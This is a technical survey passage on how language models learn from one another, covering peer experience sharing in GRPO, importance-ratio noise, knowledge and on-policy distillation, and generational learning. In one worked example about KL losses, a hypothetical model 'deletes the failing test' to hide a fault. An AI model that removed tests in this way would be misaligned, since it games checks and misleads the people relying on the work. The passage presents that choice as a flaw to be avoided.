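Language models have some advantages over the Atari agents in learning from shared experience. They have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts. The usual methods also raise or lower the probability of recorded answers directly, so one overestimated value can't determine the model's behaviour. In most sharing schemes, each model also continues to learn from its own attempts.

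*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, SAPO, from Gensyn, a company that develops software for training models across many people's computers. In the main experiment, eight copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights trained separately on nine kinds of puzzle, including arithmetic, logic and calendar problems, and exchanged their attempts as plain text. A model that received a peer's attempt treated it as its own, no matter how unlikely it would have been to write that text.

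In each round, every model trained on eight samples, each consisting of eight attempts at one question. Without sharing, the models collected a total reward of 562 during training. The total rose to 854 when two of the eight samples came from peers and to 1,093 when four did, but fell to 946 when six did.

The comparison gives sharing an advantage, because only the models that shared could filter samples. Before choosing from the common pool, they discarded samples whose eight attempts had all earned the same reward, which provide no training signal under GRPO. The models without sharing had to use whatever they produced. If only a quarter of samples are informative, a model on its own gets two useful samples per round, while a model that takes four from peers gets five, one of its own and four from others. Amico and colleagues did not test a model that generated extra attempts and filtered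 its own samples. However, the sharing models achieved their totals with fewer attempts, since a model that took four samples from peers had to answer only four questions per round instead of eight.

Taking six samples from peers worked less well than taking four, and with six, the models' rewards rose and fell sharply during training. Filtering cannot explain the worse result, because taking six would have given each model even more informative data. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse ones, and that the common pool got worse because every model took a lot from it and contributed little.

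Some lessons spread easily. The researchers first gave the models a separate reward for writing answers in the format the checking program expected, but soon removed it because the format spread through the group almost immediately.

Gensyn also ran a public trial with thousands of volunteers, in which models took samples from the pool at random without filtering them. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion weights did significantly better than the same models training alone. This suggests filtering was not the only reason for the gain in the main experiment. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion weights, which were stronger to begin with, did about equally well with and without sharing.

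### What should peers share?

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three things that models can share while they train with GRPO. The main experiment paired Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, with the general model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Both models attempted the same mathematics problems, five times each.

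The most direct option is to share whole rollouts, so that each model trains on its own five attempts and its peer's five. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the system converts the peer's text into the learner's tokens. The models also assign different probabilities to the same text. To correct for this, the system adds up the peer's log-probabilities for each word and spreads the total over the learner's tokens for that word.

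Sharing only reward statistics avoids this conversion. Each model trains on its own attempts, but their scores also depend on its peer's results. If a model gets one attempt in five right, GRPO normally compares that success with an average of 0.2, so it counts +0.8. If the peer gets four in five right, the average over both is 0.5, and a fully pooled calculation would count the success as +0.5. Liu and colleagues used a weaker mixture of the two. If all five of a model's attempts fail and the peer succeeds, the model gets a signal that its attempts were poor, but no information about how the peer solved the problem.

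The most selective option is to share a verified success only when a model has none of its own. The model learns from its own rollouts on every problem. If all its attempts at a problem fail and its peer finds a right answer, it also trains on one of the peer's correct solutions. Cai and colleagues' method used a teacher's solutions in the same way, but here the teacher is another learner.

Sharing successes raised scores the most. Training alone with GRPO raised the mathematics model's score on the MATH test by 16.9 points and the general model's by 21.5, while adding shared successes raised them by 17.9 and 25.3. Each result comes from a single training run, so the mathematics model's extra point could easily be chance. The general model's extra 3.8 points are better evidence. Sharing reward statistics mostly matched or slightly improved on training alone. Sharing whole rollouts helped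 the stronger model for part of the run, but it held back the weaker one and lowered the pair's average score.

The gain from shared successes came from very few examples. In a batch of 256 problems, the mathematics model used its peer's successes on nine and the general model did so on seven. These examples added less than 1% to the text the models processed, whereas sharing all rollouts required each model to score every attempt by its peer.

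Training on a peer's successes after reinforcement learning had finished left the two models 8.1 and 6.9 points below their scores after GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to examples the models didn't need and to the lack of practice on their own attempts alongside those examples. But the later training also used a different step size and changed only an adapter, so timing may not fully explain the drop.

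### Why another model's rollouts are noisy

The importance ratio corrects for the fact that a peer chooses its answers differently, but the correction adds noise. If the learner gives an answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the peer gives it with probability $\mu(y)$, the average of the squared ratio over the peer's answers is

$$\sum_y\mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}.$$

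Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the corrected policy gradient is at most this sum times a constant that depends on the largest possible advantage and gradient. The sum is 1 if the two policies are identical and larger if they differ.

Suppose the learner chooses between two repairs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the peer chooses each half the time, the sum is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.5}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.5}=1.64.$$

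If the peer has the opposite preference, the sum is $0.81/0.1+0.01/0.9$, or 8.11. Dividing the number of the peer's rollouts by this sum gives a rough estimate of how many of the learner's own rollouts would be equally useful.

| Peer's probabilities | Sum of $\pi^2/\mu$ | Value of 100 peer rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.64 | 61 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 8.11 | 12 |

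In the last case, only about one rollout in ten contains the repair that the learner prefers, so that rollout must be given a weight of nine. A batch of ten has a 35% chance of containing no such rollout, which leaves the learner with no information about the choice it makes most often.

The sums for independent choices multiply, so ten choices like the one in the middle row give a sum of about 140. Even a peer with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, almost the same as the learner's, gives a sum of about 44 after 1,000 choices. Limiting the ratios, as PPO does, reduces this noise.

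Leaving out the correction can be worse. Liu and colleagues construct a case with three answers, of which only the first is right. With one choice of numbers, the learner gives the answers with probabilities of 33%, 63% and 4%, and the peer with 4%, 4% and 92%. Nearly all the peer's rollouts contain the third answer, so training on them mainly makes that answer less likely. The freed probability goes to the second answer, the wrong answer the learner already gives most often. The right answer ends up slightly less likely than before, even though every reward was accurate.

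The correction also made a large difference in the real models. When they shared rollouts without it, the mathematics model ended at 58% on MATH, compared with 69% with the correction, and the general model's score peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. SAPO used no such correction and still did well, perhaps because its eight models started as copies and remained fairly similar.

### Making shared rollouts work

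Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from sharing whole rollouts. Their method, HACPO, trains different models on one another's attempts at mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on seven tests for three pairs of models. For comparison, each model also trained alone on twice as many of its own attempts, so it learned from as much data as a model that shared attempts.

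| Model (and peer) | Before training | Alone, double attempts | Simple sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (4B-Instruct) | 63.5 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4B) | 78.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (4B-Base) | 33.8 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (1.7B-Base) | 41.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Llama-3.2-3B) | 41.2 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 28.9 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 37.2 |

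Sharing without HACPO's adjustments was worse than training alone for every model, and it left both models in the first pair below their starting scores. With the adjustments, every model did better than it did alone. The paper puts the average gain at 3.6 points, but it gives Llama's HACPO average as 39.0 when the seven scores average 37.2. Using the lower figure makes the average gain 3.3 points. (The paper also gives 52.6 instead of 53.3 for simple sharing in the fifth row.)

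One of the adjustments allows for differences in ability. Suppose a learner gets 20% of its attempts right and its peer gets 40%. Their combined average is 30%, so the learner's ordinary results look poor by comparison and its peer's look good. HACPO halves the peer's rewards when it calculates the learner's average, which brings the average back to 20%. Without this adjustment, the 1.7-billion-weight model scored 46.5, the same as when it trained alone with twice as many attempts.

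HACPO also gives more weight to rollouts from stronger peers and less to answers the learner would have been unlikely to write. It adjusts the importance ratio for answer length and caps the ratio at 1 for a peer's rollouts. The lower limit starts at 0.8 and rises during each round of updates so that peers' data don't dominate the later updates. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits, training became very unstable.

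These results make it less likely that sharing rollouts is inherently a bad idea. The method Liu and colleagues tested corrected for the peer's probabilities but measured both models' attempts against a common average, which HACPO avoids. Nobody has yet compared HACPO directly with sharing only successes, which is simpler and needs much less computation.

The gains also seem fairly robust. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.7- and 4-billion-weight base models with five random seeds. On one mathematics test, HACPO beat training alone by an average of 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger. In a group of three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than it did when trained alone with three times as many attempts.

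It also helped if the peer was learning. With a stronger peer whose weights stayed fixed, the 1.7-billion-weight model averaged 45.2, slightly less than the 46.7 it reached alone with the normal number of attempts. When both models trained, it reached 49.3.

### How different should peers be?

A peer is useful when it solves problems that the learner cannot, but its solutions are easier to use if they resemble what the learner would write. Liu and colleagues measured how similar peers and learners were both in the problems they could solve and in the way they wrote solutions.

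They gave 500 mathematics problems to each of two pairs of models. One pair was the two Qwen models from the main experiment, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Each model solved about 65% of the problems, and in both pairs, 74% of the problems were solved by at least one of the two models. When one model failed, its peer succeeded between 21% and 26% of the time, and the rate was slightly higher for the two Qwen models. So the models from different families were no better at solving problems the other had missed.

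Their solutions were much harder to share, though. Even after adjusting for length, 70% of answers shared between Qwen and Phi had an importance ratio outside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, compared with 11% between the two Qwen models. The peer from another family provided less usable rollouts, and its successes were no more valuable. This may not be a general rule, since the comparison covered only two pairs.

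An agent can also learn from a weaker peer. Zhang and colleagues found that their 1.7-billion-weight model succeeded more often than their 4-billion-weight model on 8.4% of problems. The stronger model in each of their pairs improved too, by 1.9 to 2.6 points, though it may have learned as much from the weaker model's mistakes as from its successes.

Peers don't even have to differ in ability, because luck also makes their results differ. If a learner succeeds with probability $p$ and its peer with probability $q$, and each makes $K$ attempts, the chance that the learner fails every time while the peer succeeds at least once is

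$$(1-p)^K\left[1-(1-q)^K\right].$$

Suppose two identical models each attempt a problem five times, with a 10% chance of success per attempt. The chance that a given model fails every time while its peer succeeds at least once is 24%. A peer with a success rate of 50% would raise this to 57%, but two identical models can still help each other quite often. This is probably part of why SAPO's eight copies gained from sharing. If their owners are willing to keep the weights the same, identical models can do better by averaging their gradients, which avoids the problem of learning from a different policy.

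Liu and colleagues report the largest gains from sharing successes for two models of different families, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B. On several tests of common sense and science, these models scored 10 to 30 points higher than with GRPO alone. But a correct answer in the wrong format counted as wrong, and several of the models tested this way had low scores before training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from one model learning the answer format from the other, as happened quickly in SAPO.

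Sharing successes helps less as the learner improves. If both models succeed half the time, the chance that the learner needs help and its peer can provide it is only 3%. Sharing also doesn't help with problems that no peer can solve. In the batch of 256 problems where the two Qwen models helped each other 16 times, neither model found a right answer to 61 of the problems.

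## How much of a capability passes by imitation?

In the tandem experiments, a passive agent learned much more by training to reproduce the active agent's outputs (distillation) than by training on the active agent's experience. How much skill a student gains from its teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs it sees and whether it practises on its own attempts or the teacher's.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

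Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They treat a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of any shape can try to learn. They point out that people tend to identify this knowledge with the network's weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of another shape could have the same knowledge.

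Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good network assigns almost all the probability to "car", but it assigns much more to "garbage truck" than to "carrot". An ordinary label contains nothing about trucks or carrots. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that if a teacher gives several labels a high probability, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them.

The trouble is that these small probabilities hardly affect training. A network first computes a score $z_i$ for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

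$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. If the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can easily learn that a BMW looks more like a truck than a carrot. Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

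Hinton and his co-authors tested imitation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, closing about 90% of the gap. The large network had learned partly from shifted copies of the images, which the smaller network never saw.

In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, because it had learned which features of other digits resemble a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave for those digits. Most of its errors occurred because it scored "3" too low on every image. After the researchers raised one number in the network to correct this, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, though the researchers used the test images to choose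 the size of the correction.

Knowledge distillation was in use before it had that name. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Cristian Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large group of models. In 2015, Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind applied it to reinforcement learning. Their method, policy distillation, trained a network to match the outputs of agents that had learned Atari games, and a single network could learn several games from separate agents.

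In codistillation, which Rohan Anil and colleagues at Google described in 2018, two or more networks train at the same time without a finished teacher, and each also learns to match the others' predictions. Slightly outdated predictions work well enough, so the networks need to exchange weights only occasionally. Unlike copies that average their gradients, they don't need identical weights.

### Two ways to measure a mismatch

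A student rarely matches its teacher exactly, so the training program needs a rule for which mismatches matter most. If the teacher gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, the two usual losses are

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both losses are zero when the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

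Suppose a teacher can respond to the payment fault by checking the body of the reply, slowing down the requests, or deleting the failing test, which hides the fault without repairing it. The table compares two imperfect students.

| | Check the body | Slow the requests | Delete the test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
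| Student B | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Student A scores better under forward KL, and student B scores better under reverse KL. Forward KL weights each outcome by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes B heavily for neglecting the second repair, which the teacher often chooses. It penalizes A only a little for deleting the test, because the teacher rarely does that. Reverse KL weights each outcome by the student's own probability, so it penalizes A heavily for deleting the test, which A does 30% of the time and the teacher almost never does. It penalizes B only moderately for committing to one good repair.

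A student that could match the teacher perfectly would end up with the same probabilities under either loss. The choice of loss matters when the student is too small to match the teacher perfectly, or when training stops early.

### Training on written answers

Companies that sell access to a teacher model often return only its text, not its probabilities. A developer can still train the student on the teacher's answers, and on average this also minimises the forward KL. The forward KL equals $\sum_i p_i\ln p_i-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$, and the student can change only the second sum. If the teacher writes many answers, outcome $i$ appears in about a fraction $p_i$ of them, so the student's average loss on them is approximately $-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$. Training on answers therefore aims at the same result as training on probabilities, but it is noisier, so the student needs more examples.

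This method is weak because the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one slip is 63%, and on average 37% of the tokens come at or after the first slip. From then on, the student is continuing a text unlike any in its training data. In the payment case, if the teacher always opens the right file, its text never shows how to recover from opening the wrong one. Each new mistake takes the student further from what it has practised, so the problem is worst on long tasks.

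### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by letting the student write. The teacher then reads the student's attempt and computes how probable it would have made each token. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, write the grade for token $y_i$ as

$$A_i=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

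If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the grade is +0.47 and training makes it more likely. The average grade over the student's own choices is minus the reverse KL, so this training lowers the reverse KL. The grades replace the advantages in an ordinary policy gradient, so an existing reinforcement learning program needs very little change.

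Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example of such grades. A puzzle asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the answer is none, because they melt. The student got it wrong by treating it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the preceding text. A reward based on the final answer would have shown that the attempt failed, but not where the reasoning went wrong.

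A model reads text much faster than it writes it, so this method saves time by having the student write and the large teacher only read and grade. The student doesn't have to finish its attempts either. But the teacher can grade only what the student writes, so a student that never tries the right approach won't get a high grade for it. Developers therefore usually train the student on written answers first. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this procedure for six of the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

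An earlier version of a model can also be its teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, mixed with some ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-question score to 41%. By contrast, training Qwen3-32B on its own written answers lowered its instruction-following score at every practical step size. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch of answers differs a little from the model's true average, so training gradually moves the model away from the version that wrote the answers.

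### Imitation compared with rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested both kinds of training on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one version trained on rewards for more than 10,000 steps. The other trained on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and received no rewards.

| Test | Trained on rewards | Trained on R1's answers | R1 itself |
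|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The student did better on every test, and on AIME it came within about seven points of a teacher some 20 times its size. But R1 had learned its skill through reinforcement learning, so the full cost of the student's skill includes that training. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

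The Qwen3 Technical Report compares the scores and computing time of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and later papers often quote the results. Both methods started from an 8-billion-weight model that had already learned from written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The report doesn't state whether the 1,800 hours include running the teacher model, and they can't include training it.

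Thinking Machines got a similar result with its own setup, where about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised a student's score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% by training on more written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to write the answers is included.

Another experiment compared how much training it takes to find a strategy with how much it takes to copy one. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than ten steps. On this account, reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a strategy, while a student needs to learn only the strategy that the search ended with. Copying therefore saves the most compute when the teacher took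 a lot of compute to train and has many students.

For developers who have only a small set of problems with checked answers, *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using rewards to train models that can explore and discover better behaviour, then using a teacher's token-by-token grades to compress that behaviour into another model.

It is less clear whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities. The Qwen team argues that it does, because it raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. On AIME 2025, distillation raised the share from 83.3% to 86.7%. But each contest has only 30 problems, so each rise is one extra problem.

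*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used many more attempts and found the opposite on the same contest. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher was a 4-billion-weight model trained with GRPO. The table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems each model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
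|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| 64 | 35.0% | 33.6% | 63.1% |
| 1,024 | 70.0% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

With one attempt per problem, the student closed about two fifths of the gap with its teacher. With 1,024 attempts, it solved five fewer problems than before. It also did worse on AIME 2025, but not on AIME 2026. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in models trained on rewards, and reverse KL is a likely reason for it here. Like student B in the worked example, the model became more reliable by no longer using approaches that occasionally worked.

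### Does every token teach something new?

A model learns at most a fixed number of bits from the reward for each attempt, but Thinking Machines argues that the number it learns through distillation is proportional to the attempt's length. If so, a model would learn seven times as much from an attempt of 7,000 tokens as from one of 1,000.

Yao and colleagues tested this on one mathematics problem. They recorded 64 attempts by a student model with 1.5 billion weights and trained it on these alone. One run used the first 128 tokens of each attempt, and another used up to 7,168. More tokens helped at first, but beyond 1,024 the student's scores on two mathematics contests hardly improved.

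Either the student had little to learn from the later tokens, or it could learn the same things from the earlier ones. To find out which, the researchers divided attempts into four blocks of 1,024 tokens and trained a separate student on each block. They then measured how much the difference between each student's log-probabilities and the teacher's had shrunk on all four blocks.

| Student trained on | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
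|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Block 2 | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% |
| Block 3 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% |
| Block 4 | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% |

A student could learn the last block almost as well as the first, so the later tokens did contain something to learn. But training on any block also removed between 46.5% and 70.4% of the difference in blocks the student had not trained on, so much of what it learns from the teacher's grades is evidently common to the whole attempt.

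The overlap also appeared with many different problems. Yao and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each stretch of 128 tokens, and the gradients all pointed partly in the same direction, in both mathematics and programming. Subtracting the average gradient from each one left remainders that differed between stretches. Past the first 1,024 tokens, the remainders also differed almost completely from one set of attempts to another.

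This suggests that training can skip many of the later tokens but not all of them. Yao and colleagues drew a random maximum length for each batch, so most attempts stopped early and some ran to 7,168 tokens. In mathematics, the student scored 63.2%, against 62.5% for full-length training, and used 45% as much compute per step. When 97% of the batches stopped at 1,024 tokens, the score fell to 58.2%. Programming needed long attempts more often, and shortening them reduced compute by about 40%.

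Training on longer attempts can even make a model worse. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.0% on four sets of contest problems before training, 38.1% after training on attempts of 256 tokens, and 32.7% after training on attempts of 2,048 tokens.

Different problems also seem to teach much the same thing. Thinking Machines ran on-policy distillation on a single calculus problem, with 5,120 attempts in all, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. One calculus problem is too little to teach contest mathematics, so the student probably had most of the skill already and was learning to use it as the teacher does. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yi Ding and Ruqi Zhang, in which students improved substantially even when the teacher's feedback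 was noisy, and some of the gain appeared with no teacher at all. The rise in a student's score after distillation is therefore an upper estimate of what it got from the teacher.

Grading each token still gives much more information than a single pass or fail. But in the best direct comparison, distillation took a seventh to a tenth as many steps as reinforcement learning, a far smaller reduction than if it were proportional to the thousands of tokens graded.

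### Passing skills between model families

Matching probabilities token by token is awkward when two models divide text into tokens differently. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving every model the same list of actions, which any model can read whatever its vocabulary. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent might choose between (A) opening the fridge and (B) picking up the mug. The model reads the situation and the list once and gives a probability for each letter, without writing out its reasoning.

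A model from the Qwen3.5 family first learned the tasks from rewards and solved 98.5% of 134 unseen games. The researchers kept its choices from successful games, shuffled the menus, and trained students from the older Qwen2.5 family on them. The students with 1.5 and 7 billion weights solved 99.3% to 100% of the unseen games before receiving any rewards themselves. When trained with rewards alone, the smaller of the two had reached only 80% to 85%.

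The skill also passed to ordinary language models that write their commands as text. One of the trained Qwen2.5 students played each training game once, and other models trained on its commands. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B then solved every unseen game, and SmolLM2-1.7B solved 96.3%. One complete run took 12.7 GPU-hours, including the teacher's training, and brought a text-writing student to 99.3%, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 17.3 GPU-hours to bring the same model to 86.6%.

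A separate program helped these models by recording where the agent was, what it was holding and what it had already found, and adding this to the model's context. Without this record, the text-writing Qwen2.5 student solved 90.5% of the unseen games. The agent also chooses from a limited list of actions at each step, and a successful game shows exactly which ones to take. The result shows that a difference in model family need not matter, but few real tasks are so easy to write down, so it doesn't show that open-ended skills would pass as completely.

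### Small students and copied style

DeepSeek's students show how much a small model can lose. All of them learned from R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

| Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 57.5 |

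A student's performance depends on what its base model had already learned as well as on its size. The Llama student with 70 billion weights did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

A more capable network can be a worse teacher for a very small student. In 2019, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found that small image networks sometimes learned less from a large teacher than from a medium-sized one. It helped to distill the large network into a medium-sized one first, and then distill that into the small one. Hinton and colleagues had seen a milder sign of the same problem in a student with only 30 units in each layer. It did best at moderate temperatures, which let it ignore the outcomes to which the teacher gave the lowest probabilities. A small student can't reproduce all the detail in its teacher's outputs, and a more detailed teacher gives it more to select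 from.

On-policy distillation can also fail for reasons nobody has fully explained. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), the standard method made Google's Gemma4-E4B, already a strong model, substantially worse at mathematics, programming and science.

Copied style is harder to notice, because the student's answers look right. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. People who compared the answers rated the students highly, but on tests of knowledge and skill, the students improved little at tasks that the training answers did not cover well. As Thinking Machines puts it, a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

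This is probably because a teacher's style appears in every answer, while any one fact appears in very few. A few thousand answers can teach a student model to write in tidy, confident paragraphs, but they can't teach it everything the teacher knows. An answer that states a fact the student hasn't seen before may mainly teach it to sound sure. Imitation also passes on things nobody meant to teach, including faults.

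DeepSeek's student models avoided this problem because their training was much closer to what the tests measured. They learned from hundreds of thousands of R1's answers, which show the working step by step, and were tested on mathematics contests, where style earns no credit.

### When can a student surpass its teacher?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher, so any advantage must come from something else, sometimes the training itself. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes "born-again" networks, which Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues introduced in 2018. The student has the same design as its teacher and learns from the teacher's outputs, but can outperform it.

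A student can outperform its teacher more dependably when it trains only on the teacher's correct answers. Suppose a teacher tries approach X on a problem 30% of the time and succeeds, and tries approach Y the other 70% and fails. If a developer keeps only the successful attempts, the student sees only X and can solve the problem every time. Chen and colleagues filtered their data this way for Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The student solved 69.3% of the test problems, compared with the teacher's 67.4%, and further training on rewards raised this to 70.2%. With 1,024 problems, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

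Even a very small student can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) used a teacher with 8 billion weights that solved 64.5% of a set of logic puzzles. A student with 0.6 billion weights eventually solved more of them when trained with the paper's method, OPRD. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's performance collapsed midway through training, then recovered but stayed below the teacher's.

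A teacher may also be weaker than its student from the start, for instance when a developer saves money by doing the reinforcement learning on a small model. Copying the small model's probabilities would pass on its limitations. Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the small model's probability of checking the reply's body from 2% to 10%, while the large student already does so 40% of the time. The ordinary grade for that choice is $\ln(0.10/0.40)$, or −1.4, which would make the student worse. Grading by how the teacher changed instead gives $\ln(0.10/0.02)$, or +1.6, and improves the student. To calculate this grade, the developer needs the teacher from both before and after its training.

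## How does learning pass from one generation of agents to the next?

A student that surpasses its teacher can teach another student. If this keeps working, each generation of agents starts from what earlier ones learned and adds to it, which researchers call cultural accumulation. But some knowledge can be lost at each handover. The outcome depends largely on whether a new agent inherits nothing, a rule for learning, an earlier agent's weights, or only the chance to watch an earlier agent at work.

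### The Baldwin effect

Animals inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents learned. Learning can still influence which genes spread, as the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed how strong this Baldwin effect can be. In its simulation, each organism has a network with 20 possible connections and gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly. A gene switches each connection on, switches it off or leaves it to learning. The organism learns by trying random settings for the open connections and stops when it finds the correct combination.

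If genes set all 20 connections, a random set of genes would be right about once in a million. An organism with 19 correct genes would do no better than one with none, so natural selection could not favour partly correct sets. But an organism with ten correct genes and ten connections left to learning has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right network on each try, and a 62% chance within 1,000 tries. With 15 correct genes and five connections left to learning, it has a 96% chance within 100 tries. Correct genes therefore spread even when an organism has only some of them. Evolution found the right network after far fewer than a million organisms when they could learn, but never found it when they could not.

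What a parent learned is lost when it dies, and its offspring inherit only the genes that made learning easier. In a later commentary, Houghton writes that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The effect fades once only a few connections remain open to learning, because organisms then learn them so quickly that they gain little from having the right genes. The effect also matters only for problems that evolution could hardly solve alone.

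Hinton and Nowlan explain that it would be hard to write a learned skill directly into the genes, because something would have to work backwards from the skill, through learning and development, to the genetic changes that would produce it. Neural networks avoid this difficulty because training changes the same weights that a developer copies.

### Inheriting a way to learn

Genes also supply the ability to learn, and an artificial agent can inherit a similar ability. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones from little experience. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes two ways to do this. One is to find starting weights from which a single gradient step on a new task gives a good policy. The other is to use a network with an internal state, which can learn a new task while its weights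 stay fixed.

RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues described in 2016, takes the second approach. The network receives its last action and reward along with each new observation, and keeps its internal state from one trial to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all trials of a task.

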